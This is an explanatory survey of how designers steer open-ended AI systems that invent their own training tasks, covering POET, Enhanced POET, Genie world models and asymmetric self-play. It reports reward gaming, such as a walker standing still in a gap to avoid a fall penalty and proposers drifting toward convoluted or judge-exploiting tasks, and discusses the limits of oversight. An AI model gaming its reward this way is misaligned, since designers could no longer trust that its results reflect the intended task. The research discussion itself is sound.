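# Designer Control over the Goals and Tasks That Open-Ended AI Systems Propose for Themselves

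## What a self-proposed task consists of and where a designer can act

Most machine-learning systems train on tasks that people wrote, collected or programmed, but some make up their own. In these systems, a proposer invents a task, a solver attempts it, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The outcome is then used to train the solver and often the proposer. Researchers have built such systems with simulated walkers on obstacle courses, language models that write programming problems, and software agents that invent tasks to do on websites. Designers of these systems don't write the individual tasks, so they have to influence what the solver practises in other ways.

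An imaginary simulated kitchen illustrates the terms. It contains a robot arm and forty objects, and a language model proposes chores one sentence at a time, such as "put the red mug in the sink". The robot's controller is a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that takes in the robot's observations and gives a probability to each possible action. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing. The sum of the rewards over one attempt is the return, and training changes the network so that the average return rises. For this chore, the simplest reward is 1 at the end if the mug is in the sink and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the robot's success rate on the chore, written p, which a designer estimates by letting the robot try the chore several times and counting the successes.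 A curriculum is the order in which the robot meets its tasks, typically from easy to hard.

### Why a system would set its own tasks

One reason to have a system propose its own tasks is the limited supply of human-made data. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of large language models are running out of good human-made data, and that progress from human supervision has slowed as a result. Self-play, in which copies of one system or roles within it set tasks for each other, could provide an unlimited supply of tasks.

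The other reason is how training uses reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the solver tries a task several times, and each try is compared with the group's average. The advantage of try i is (rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the robot tries eight times to open a jar and succeeds twice. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training moves the policy towards what it did in the successful tries. If all eight tries fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. This explains the interest in a quantity called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. Learnability is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

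In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-1.7B attempted 2,000 competition mathematics problems 64 times each and never solved 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of GRPO training on the full set, it still failed more than three quarters of the 147 in all eight tries. But given the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, the untrained model solved 34% of these problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 2.2% without help.

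An easier version of a hard task can get learning started, and people can arrange the easier versions by hand. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a robot controller that at first succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three suites of simulated tasks and in 0.4% on a longer-horizon suite. Its developers trained it on the three easier suites first and added harder tasks once it began to succeed. A proposer is meant to take over this work. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supplying problems that "bridge the gap" between what the solver can do and what nobody has yet got it to do.

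### What "open-ended" means

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found the term "open-ended" applied to intelligent machines as early as 1969. Artificial life researchers later used it when studying the conditions under which simulated evolution keeps producing new forms. Roboticists interested in child development used it for agents that keep acquiring skills, including autotelic agents, which generate and pursue their own goals.

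*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition in which an open-ended system must produce a sequence of artifacts (in the kitchen, chores) that is both novel and learnable to an observer trying to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The sequence is novel if for every t and every later T there is some T′ beyond T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. It is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T, so seeing more of the past always improves prediction. A television that shows static is learnable but stops being novel, because the observer soon knows that every pixel is random. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels may stay novel, but it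 is not learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next.

Because no real run lasts forever, Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. They put its horizon at about one month of training, after which novelty began to level off. In ordinary use, "open-ended" is applied even more loosely, to any system that keeps producing new and learnable tasks for as long as its designers run it.

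The definition leaves out the designer's purpose. A kitchen that moved from cooking to arranging spoons in ever more intricate ways could satisfy both conditions, at least for an observer who cares about spoons. Hughes and colleagues accept this. In their definition, only the observer's choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting, and they warn that a system in a broad domain may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

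### The parts of a task and the six points of control

A task has four parts: a starting situation (the mug is on the counter), the rules by which the situation changes (the simulator's physics), a goal (the mug is in the sink), and a test or reward that determines whether the solver reached the goal. A person or a system must supply each part. Bailey and colleagues note that a fully general proposer would have to produce the whole environment and its reward function. Their proposer writes only a mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the Lean compiler checks whether the solver has proved it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this division more generally, with a model generating the questions while the environment's rules and the verifier stay outside its control. In other systems the proposer also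 writes the environment and the success test as code, and a language model's judgment of what is interesting helps select among the results.

However a task is divided into parts, the designer can act at six points: the task space; the proposer's reward; the seeds, prompts and targets; the admission filter; the judge; and human inspection during the run.

The task space is the set of all chores the proposer can express, and the encoding determines it. If the proposer picks one of forty objects and one of twelve places from menus, it can only ever propose 480 chores. If it writes free sentences, the space is practically unlimited and includes dangerous chores such as "heat the cutlery in the microwave". Menus give the designer the firmest control, because no amount of training lets the proposer choose something that isn't on them, but the proposer also runs out of new chores sooner. Hughes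 and colleagues attribute AdA's levelling-off partly to the limited richness of its task space.

The proposer's reward determines which chores in that space it comes to favour. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a common form of this reward. The solver tries a proposed task k times, and the proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of successes, provided that s is neither 0 nor 1. The proposer therefore earns most from chores the robot rarely manages. Other designers reward learnability, or regret, which is the best achievable score on a task minus the solver's own. These are all proxies for how much the solver gains from practising the task, which is harder to measure. If the robot succeeds three times in ten both at carrying a full pan to the stove and at balancing a spoon on the tap, any reward that depends on s alone is the same for both, even if the solver would gain more from practising one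 of them.

Seeds are example chores that the designer gives the proposer, and a prompt is the instruction that goes with them. Targets are the chores the designer ultimately wants done, such as two hundred that real households asked for. Yu and colleagues tested how strongly seeds influence proposals. They had several language models write 1,000 requests per condition, with and without 175 seed instructions. They compared the requests by their position in a space of meanings and by the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Without seeds, the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1, and requests differed markedly between models. Every way of using seeds brought the requests closer to the seed set. The most effective, which showed the proposer the seed collection as a whole, raised the score to 29.1, above the seeds' own score of 20.0. Good seeds can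 therefore both direct a proposer and widen its range. The models had not yet gone through any self-play, so the result covers only their starting proposals and is no evidence of what they would propose after months of reward.

The admission filter determines which proposed tasks reach the solver. In the kitchen, it might reject chores that mention an object the kitchen lacks, near-copies of earlier chores, and chores the robot failed in all of sixteen trial attempts. The filter changes what the solver practises now, while the reward changes what the proposer writes later. A filter that relies on the solver's own record can't distinguish impossible chores from those that are merely too hard for now, because the robot can fail all sixteen attempts at either kind.

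The judge decides whether the mug is in the sink. It can be a short program that reads the mug's coordinates from the simulator or, less reliably, a vision model that looks at a picture. Of the two, only the vision model can judge a task like "Tidy the counter nicely". The judge's errors usually affect both the solver and the proposer, since most proposers are rewarded based on the solver's success rate, which the judge determines. If the judge accepts a mug beside the sink, the robot learns to leave mugs there, and the proposer's reward is based on the wrong success rate. *J-Zero* (2026) trains its judge along with the other two roles, on the premise that the judge's ability to evaluate limits self-improvement.

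Last, a person can read the proposed tasks during the run. Bailey and colleagues did this in a long test run, noting what was wrong with the generated problems and rewriting the instructions of the model that scored proposals until the flaws went away. Inspection takes human hours, and it can change the run only through the other five points or by stopping it. But it is the only point at which someone can notice a fault that no designer thought to measure.

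### Three kinds of drift

Drift occurs when the proposed tasks move away from the designer's intent. It takes three forms, and a designer needs a separate measurement for each.

In the simplest form, the share of valid tasks falls as more of them are impossible, contradictory or paired with a wrong test. A designer can measure this by periodically sampling tasks and having them checked by something more reliable than the system's own judge, such as a person, a stronger model or a program. The risk is greatest when the system supplies its own answers. One common substitute for an answer key is a majority vote among the solver's attempts. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports results for such votes with the language model Qwen3-4B, which made eight attempts at each of 29,434 problems. When at least half the attempts agreed, the agreed answer was right 87% of the time. The figure was 69%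 for problems the model was unsure of, meaning that no answer won more than six of the eight votes. A proposer that is rewarded more for harder problems is therefore pushed toward the ones where the votes are least reliable.

Tasks may also stay valid while their content drifts away from the seeds or targets. The designer can detect this by measuring the distance between proposals and seeds in an embedding space, computing a diversity score such as Vendi, or counting a telltale feature. Bailey and colleagues counted theorems whose conclusion was a disjunction ("A or B"), and the share rose above 80% in a run without the model that scored proposals for relevance and clarity. The compiler could still check these theorems, but they were convoluted and of little use. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also treat the drift towards artificially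 complex theorems as a known problem in the field. Yu and colleagues warn that this kind of narrowing does not show up immediately in benchmark results, so a designer who watches only the benchmarks will notice it late.

In the remaining form, the proposer's score rises but results on the targets do not. A designer can check for this only if there are targets, by plotting the two together and adding a comparison run in which the proposer gets no training of its own. *CompassPlay* includes such a comparison, with a model that practised for 200 steps on programming tasks it had made itself. Average accuracy on three coding benchmarks was 56.9% with the difficulty reward and 55.0% with no reward for the proposer. On five mathematics benchmarks, a subject outside the practice tasks, the figures were 47.7% and 48.0%. The difficulty reward therefore gave about two points on coding and no visible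 gain on mathematics, though the run without a proposer reward was done only once.

### How indirect the control is

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that a designer influences the products of open-ended search only indirectly. They distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, such as a useful kitchen robot that hurts nobody. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm applies. The agent incentives are whatever a learning agent comes to pursue for itself. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective; for example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good, and the designer resembles "the regulator of an economy" more than the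 designer of a product. Their main example is biological evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction yet produced intelligent humans who use birth control.

The argument rests largely on analogies, some of which suggest that designers can keep control and others that they can't. Breeders produced tame foxes within thirty generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control pests did great ecological damage and didn't solve the pest problem. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they propose a usable experiment: run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies diverge.

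They also wrote before proposers could follow plain-language instructions. A designer who can type "write chores that help an elderly person live alone" has more direct control than evolution offered, at least over the first batch. That control weakens over a long run. Bailey and colleagues instructed their proposer throughout to write simpler relatives of a given unsolved theorem, but without the extra scoring it still ended up writing its either-or statements.

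In *Position*, which first circulated in 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, so a safety check on today's output does not certify tomorrow's. They want researchers to deal with these risks before large-scale deployment. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), Lehman and other proponents argue that open-ended search prepares agents for situations no designer foresaw, which optimisation towards a fixed objective cannot do. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness developed together, but concede that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. The disagreement is mostly about when to address the risks, and Sheth and colleagues are not quite settled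 on that. Their statement of position asks for action "before further development", while their reply to critics denies that they want development broadly constrained.

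## POET: the environment encoding as the designer's limit

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, is a real system from Uber AI Labs with the same kind of limit as the imaginary kitchen menu of 480 chores. Its tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and a few numbers describe each course. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version. A year later, the same group replaced the numbers with a far more flexible way of drawing terrain. The two versions allow a comparison of a narrow encoding and a wide one in nearly the same simulated world.

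### How POET makes and admits courses

The walker is a two-dimensional figure with a motor at each hip and knee. A small neural network controls the four motors using 24 readings (ten distances to the terrain, plus the walker's posture and speed). At each time step the reward is 130Δx − 5Δh − 0.00035τ, where Δx is the distance gained, Δh the change in the angle of the body and τ the torque applied by the motors. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt, which otherwise lasts up to 2,000 steps. A walker has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

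POET starts each run with one flat course and one untrained walker, then builds up a population of courses, each with its own walker. It trains each walker on its course by evolution strategies (ES). It makes 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network, scores each copy on the course, and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.

New courses come from random changes to old ones. A course can have offspring once its walker scores 200 on it. The algorithm makes up to 512 offspring at a time by changing some or all of the parents' numbers, and gives each new course a copy of its parent's walker. An admission filter then discards every course on which that walker scores below 50 or above 300. Suppose a walker scores 310 on a course barely rougher than its old one, 140 on a course with low stumps, and −70 on a course with wider gaps, where it falls early. Only the course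 with stumps passes. Because 50 points are enough, the filter also admits courses that no walker can finish yet.

The algorithm ranks the courses that pass the filter by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all current and past courses. Starting with the most novel candidates, it tries the other walkers on each course, applies the 50-to-300 test again in case the course is too easy for one of them, and admits courses up to a fixed quota. Once the population reaches its cap (20 in the main 2019 runs), the algorithm moves the oldest courses to an archive.

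Walkers also move between existing courses. At regular intervals the algorithm tests each walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there, and a walker that outscores the course's current one replaces it. In three runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 such comparisons per run ended in a replacement. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without these transfers, and it solved no course in the hardest class, which has stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6.0 wide and a roughness of at least 4.5.

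POET generates courses by random mutation and selects among them using fixed thresholds and a novelty ranking. Some later systems instead train a proposer with a reward such as regret. POET's thresholds control how hard a course is for the current walkers, but only the encoding determines what a course can contain.

### What eight numbers can express

The 2019 version describes a course by five features, three of which are intervals with a lower and an upper end:

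| Terrain parameter | Value when first introduced | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (interval) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width (interval) | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height (interval) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

POET encodes each environment as eight numbers plus a stored random seed, which lets the simulator rebuild exactly the same course. The simulator picks each stump's height at random from the stump interval, and it sizes gaps and steps the same way from their own intervals. The ends of these intervals change by fixed amounts, so each end can take at most 26 values if none falls below zero.

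A designer can therefore set many limits before the run begins. No gap will be wider than 10 units, no staircase will have more than nine steps, and all stumps will share one fixed width. Moving obstacles, low ceilings and second walkers cannot occur, however long the run lasts, because the encoding cannot express them. POET's designers used this control in some experiments by allowing only one type of obstacle, and in the main runs by leaving out stairs, which mutation could not then bring back.

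In practice, the effective limits were probably lower than the maxima in the table. To measure distances between courses, Wang and colleagues defined a hypothetical course with every value at its maximum, but gave it gaps of 8, stumps of 3 and a roughness of 8, all lower than the table allows. The walker's fixed body limits how wide a gap it can jump, and the filter rejects courses on which the parent's walker makes little progress, so a run would tend to stop before it reached a stump of height 5.

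Within this small space, POET found courses that other methods could not solve. Wang and colleagues used ES to train new walkers directly on three of these courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. The best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's own walkers scored above 230. The researchers also tried a hand-made curriculum that started from flat ground and raised the numbers step by step towards a POET course, using the same amount of computation as POET. It often reached courses that met one of the three hardness conditions, but fell well short on those that met two or three.

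Because of this encoding, POET must also run out of new courses. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty, and it suggests a richer encoding as a solution.

### Enhanced POET: terrain drawn by a network

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the eight numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that draws a shape. For terrain, the network takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there, and the simulator repeats this for every x to get the whole landscape. Each node applies one of a few functions, such as a sine or a square. The first networks are very simple and draw flat or sloping ground. Mutation then changes their weights and occasionally adds or removes a node or a connection, so the landscapes become more intricate during the run.

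The designers now set properties of the network, such as how often it gains a node (a probability of 0.1 per mutation) and the maximum size of a weight (10). No setting refers to a gap or a stump. According to Wang and colleagues, such networks can in theory produce any landscape at any resolution. But each horizontal position has only one height, so tunnels and overhanging ledges are still impossible, and nothing on the course moves.

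The old novelty measure compared the eight numbers, so the group needed a new one. They considered a new course interesting if it changes which walkers do well. The algorithm runs every current and archived walker on the course, clips scores that indicate complete failure or easy success, and replaces the scores with ranks spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. With five walkers, the ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The distance is 0 if two courses put the walkers in the same order, however different the courses look, and √(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1), or about 1.6, if one exactly reverses the other's order. Wang and colleagues give the example of a walker that keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy and comes last on flat ground but comes first where there are high stumps to step over.

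The new measure needs no list of terrain features, so it works with any encoding. The designer also no longer decides how courses should differ. In the original POET, the designer chose stump height and gap width, whereas the enhanced version uses the walkers' performance to determine which differences matter.

To check whether a run was still producing anything new, the group also counted the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers the run had produced so far, taken together, and if some walker later solved it. This excludes trivial variations and impossible courses.

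They then compared the two versions, running each five times for 60,000 iterations. Each run kept up to 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original POET's count at first rose about as fast as the enhanced version's, then levelled off after around 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count kept rising almost in a straight line to the end, slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this slowdown to harder courses, on which walkers need longer to reach the score that allows offspring.

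The comparison changed the encoding, the novelty measure and the rule for moving walkers together, so it doesn't isolate the encoding's effect. Other experiments in the same paper tested the other two changes on the old eight-number courses. The new novelty measure reached the same variety and difficulty as the old one but used 82.4% more computation. The new transfer rule, which requires a visiting walker to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after a training step, reached the same variety and difficulty with 79.7% of the original computation. Neither change widened the range of courses, so the encoding is the most likely reason that only one curve flattened.

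Wang and colleagues expect that, even with the wide encoding, there will eventually be no new courses left that the walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the world of obstacle courses, not to the algorithm.

### The price of a wider encoding

In the 2020 paper, a good encoding is one that can sustain "possibilities beyond the imagination of its designer". That suits a designer who wants invention but not one who wants to know in advance what the system will practise, and no encoding can fully satisfy both. When eight numbers encode the environment, a reader can find the worst case in the table. If a network encodes it instead, someone has to draw the terrain to see what it contains, and after 60,000 iterations there are a great many networks to draw. Environments written as program code widen the space further, since code can also change the physics and the goal.

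With a wide encoding, the designer can still guarantee anything they can state as a rule and enforce in the simulator, without a complete list of possible landscapes. If one added line cuts off any terrain higher than 5 units, the network can still draw endlessly many landscapes, all within the limit. However, the designer loses the automatic exclusion of everything nobody thought of. The eight-number version ruled out low ceilings even though no designer had to think about them, but a code-writing proposer could produce them unless somebody wrote a rule against them.

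ANNECS, the count of new courses, measures the POET group's goal of continued invention fairly directly, but it does not measure whether the courses are the ones a designer wants. For a designer who needs a walker for building sites, the count could keep rising while the courses turned into increasingly strange lava fields. POET has no targets to compare its courses with.

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a search is "dangerously close to randomness". They reply that their walkers learned real skills, such as crossing very uneven ground and bracing for a landing after a long fall, which no other method they tried could teach from scratch. On 15 courses taken from early, middle and late in five runs, two standard learning algorithms given equal computation solved the early courses but did significantly worse on the middle and late ones. These results answer the charge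 of randomness but have less bearing on control, since a productive search can still leave its designer unable to say where it will go next. Wang and colleagues openly accept that uncertainty in exchange for the results.

### Limits on tasks and limits on what the walker learns

POET provides evidence that keeping every course within known limits does not keep what a walker learns within known limits.

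According to the 2019 paper, the reward places "almost no constraints" on how the walker moves, beyond encouraging it to stay upright and save effort. When Wang and colleagues trained walkers directly on a course with wide gaps, one of them slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and stood there until time ran out. It had learned to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling by standing still. The gap was well within the table's maximum, but the designers could not have predicted this behavior from the table.

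In a second case, the first course of a POET run was flat, and its walker learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. When a descendant of the course introduced small stumps, a copy of the walker had to stand up and jump. After 1,175 iterations, the algorithm moved that copy back to the flat course, where it developed a faster upright gait. The kneeling walker, trained only on the flat course for 3,000 iterations, scored 309, against 349 for the upright one. Both scores are far above 230, so the judge would have accepted either. The walker's gait on flat ground depended on its earlier training on a different course, and a list of permitted courses does not include that history.

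The encoding determines which observations come up during training, but it does not constrain the policy's actions on any others. A trained walker that meets a wall, which no course contained, will still move its legs in some way. Even during training, the encoding determines the situation but not how the policy handles it. In the imaginary kitchen, all 480 chores on the menu could be harmless, but the robot could still learn to sweep a row of glasses onto the floor because they stood between it and the mug.

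No walker has practised on a gap wider than 10 units, so a reliable jump over 15 would be surprising. The encoding also did not ensure that a walker could handle the courses it permitted. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of an Enhanced POET run on all 80, the walkers mostly did poorly on courses other than their own, including earlier and often easier ones.

The walker's body is what reliably limits its behaviour. It has four motors and no hands, so whatever it learns, it can only move two legs. The designer fixed the body separately from the terrain. The 2019 paper proposes letting the body evolve along with the courses, and also suggests evolving the reward function. Either change would loosen a limit that affects behaviour more directly than the terrain parameters do.

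### Worlds generated from a prompt

People wrote the physics in both versions of POET. Google DeepMind's Genie models do without even that. They are world models, neural networks that have learned from data to generate a scene in which a person or an agent can act. Google DeepMind (2024) said Genie 2 could generate "an endless variety" of 3D environments from a single image. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and built its worlds from a text prompt. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) explains that Genie 3 produced each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, and that objects stayed in place without an explicit 3D model of the scene.

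The newest version is Genie 4, which DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026 and opened to a small group of testers. Users can now change the weather or add people and objects by typing while the simulation runs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the model learned from data that closely reflect the physical world and uses another Google model, Gemini Omni, to keep appearance and behaviour realistic.

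The encoding here consists of the prompt and what the network learned from its training data. A user can prompt for any kitchen, but how a dropped mug behaves in it depends on what the data taught the model about falling mugs. The designer cannot look this up and can only sample a generated world by acting in it, whereas a program can draw a CPPN's landscape in full and measure it. The designer can influence the limit by choosing the data, or test for particular failures afterwards.

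News.at's *Genie 4* lists several weak points that DeepMind itself acknowledges. Details and objects can change over longer sessions or after several edits, and complex physics, legible text and spatial accuracy remain research problems. The changing objects are especially awkward for a system that sets its own tasks. If the mug disappears while the robot is carrying it, the judge records a failure the robot didn't cause, and a proposer that is rewarded more for difficult chores benefits from that failure. In POET, by contrast, the rules stay the same throughout an attempt.

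Learned models can supply the other parts of a task too. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes a setup in which the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the scene, splits a task into steps and checks whether each step succeeded. Genie supplies the situation and its rules, and Gemini supplies the steps and the test, so no part of the task needs to be a program that someone could read.

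It is unclear how soon such worlds could support a run like POET's. The Indian Express reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, while News.at notes that the company gives no maximum session length. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes two minutes as short for a long training run. But a training run consists of many short attempts, and at Genie 3's rate of 24 frames a second, two minutes would be 2,880 frames, more than the 2,000 steps a POET walker gets. Compute looks like the tighter constraint. With 512 attempts per training step, 20 courses and 25,200 iterations, a full POET run makes up to about 258 million attempts, which takes little compute with a stick figure but not with photorealistic video.

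The agent's range of actions is one firm limit that remains in these systems. Google DeepMind (2025) listed among Genie 3's shortcomings that an agent could directly perform only a restricted range of actions, even though text prompts could change the world around it in many ways. A designer can write down that range, just as they can list the walker's four motors.

DeepMind expects that an "unlimited range of realistic environments" will help train agents for the physical world. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. The objection also applies to hand-written simulators, but an engineer can find and correct the faulty line of physics code in those.

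## Asymmetric self-play and PAIRED: tasks one agent can do and another cannot

POET's filter can admit courses that no walker can finish. A more direct way to show that a task is possible is to have another agent do it. In asymmetric self-play, the proposer does each task before the solver tries it. PAIRED, a later method, has a second solver attempt every task, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two solvers' scores.

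### Proposing a task by doing it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, a proposer named Alice and a solver named Bob, to control the same body in the same world. Alice starts in a state s₀, acts for a while and then takes a STOP action in some state s\*. In the "repeat" version, the simulator resets the world to s₀ and Bob has to reach s\*. In the "reverse" version, Bob takes over at s\* and has to bring the world back to s₀. If Alice put a spoon in a drawer, Bob would have to put it in the same drawer in the repeat version, or take it out again in the reverse version.

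In the repeat version, Alice's own actions are a solution. Bob has the same body and starting point, so copying Alice would work if the world responds the same way twice, and nobody has to check whether the goal is possible. The reverse version guarantees a solution only if Bob can undo what Alice did, which he can't if, for example, Alice cracks an egg. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limited the method to worlds that are nearly reversible or that a simulator can reset. They used only the repeat version in a test with a car trapped in a valley, where rolling down to the start is far easier than climbing out.

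The rewards depend on time. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then

R_B = −γ t_B and R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A),

where γ is a scaling constant. When Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice flips a switch in 10 steps and Bob needs 25, Alice earns 15. Once Bob also needs only 10, Alice earns nothing. If Bob fails at a chore that took Alice 30 steps, t_B is 50 and Alice earns 20, but if he fails at one that took 10 steps, Alice earns 60. The best proposal is therefore the shortest task that Bob can't yet do.

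The researchers tried this in a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. In one training run, Alice at first touched nothing, then used one object per game, and later two and three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one. Bob also practised a target task, reaching a flag behind the closed door with the light off, and learned it in far fewer attempts with self-play than without.

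The designer's choice of starting situations strongly affected this benefit. The target task always starts with the light off, so Bob must learn to turn it on. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play games, the repeat version did poorly because Bob rarely began in the dark. The reverse version did well because Alice tended to turn the light off and Bob had to turn it back on.

### Why feasible goals can still be narrow

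Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in simple worlds the game should teach Bob to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They assume a finite number of states, no randomness in how the world responds, starting states that cover the whole world, and policies stored as complete tables. Suppose neither agent can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be earning zero, because any positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could speed up. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never proposed, Alice could start proposing it and earn a reward, so Bob must already be as fast as possible on every task.

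The argument fails in real training, which changes neural networks in small steps. Alice is rewarded for finding one task that is hard for Bob, and proposing a wider range of tasks doesn't increase her reward. In a test with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to favour one direction, so Bob learned mostly to swim that way. The goals were all feasible but narrower than the designers wanted. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices with a penalty for behaving alike, but they did not test this.

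### A robot arm trained only by self-play

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to supplement practice on a target task. In the OpenAI study *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues removed the target task from training. Alice and Bob each control a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice moves objects for a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments with one or two blocks), and the final arrangement becomes the goal. Bob starts from the same initial arrangement in a separate copy of the simulation. A program judges success by checking that every object is within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal.

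Alice's reward no longer depends on time:

| Goal that Alice sets | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, but an object is outside the area the arm can reach and the camera can see | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid: nothing moved, or an object fell off the table | 0 (Bob gets no turn) | 0 (Bob gets no turn) |

The table combines an admission filter with a penalty. Invalid goals never reach Bob, whatever Alice learns. Alice loses 3 points for a goal outside the area, but the goal still reaches Bob. If Bob fails at it, her total is still 3, which is more than she earns for an ordinary goal that Bob achieves. A designer who wanted to exclude such goals entirely would have to move the rule into the filter.

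Bob may not find a solution even when one is guaranteed to exist. Plappert and colleagues therefore also trained Bob to imitate Alice's actions, a technique called behavioural cloning. They used only the goals that Bob had failed to reach, because Alice may have reached a goal by accident and by a clumsy route. Without behavioural cloning, Bob failed every test task.

The tests were tasks that people had designed and kept out of Bob's training. With one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack them. Training directly on a mixture of these same tasks made no progress. The researchers also put considerable effort into three hand-made curricula. With one, the robot learned to push and flip a single block, and with another it learned nothing. With the third, which combined all their ideas, it still didn't learn to pick up or stack.

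In a larger experiment, the robot trained with up to ten objects of random shapes, then attempted tasks with objects it had never seen. Bob could set a table, stand up dominoes and arrange chess pieces with success rates that Plappert and colleagues call decent. It had more trouble with rolling balls, arched pieces that nest into a rainbow, and towers of more than three blocks. All of this took place in simulation because the method needs to reset the table exactly.

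### What kept the robot's goals varied

Several features of Plappert and colleagues' game make Alice less likely to settle on a single goal. Each game starts from a random arrangement, and in the larger experiment the number and size of the objects also vary. Alice proposes up to five goals in a row without a reset, so later goals can build on earlier ones, as when a tower of two blocks becomes a tower of three. In 20% of games, Alice or Bob plays against an older version of the other, to keep training stable and prevent forgetting. Alice also earns only 1 point for a goal that Bob has mastered, so she has a reason to look for new ones.

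Alice found goals that were missing from the researchers' own list, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with part of the arm. The evidence of variety is pictures of such goals and the breadth of Bob's test results, rather than a diversity score. When the researchers used one goal per game instead of five, Bob's progress on the test tasks became much slower and less stable. They did not test the random starts or the older opponents this way, so how much each contributed to the variety is unclear.

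Alice's reward does not favour a set table over a tower propped up by the robot's elbow. The human-designed tasks measured what Bob had learned but did not influence what Alice proposed.

### Unsupervised environment design

Alice can only rearrange a world that someone else has built. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) lets the proposer build part of the world. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, called free parameters, and each way of filling them in is a level. The method then chooses which levels the solver trains on, a problem Dennis and colleagues call unsupervised environment design (UED).

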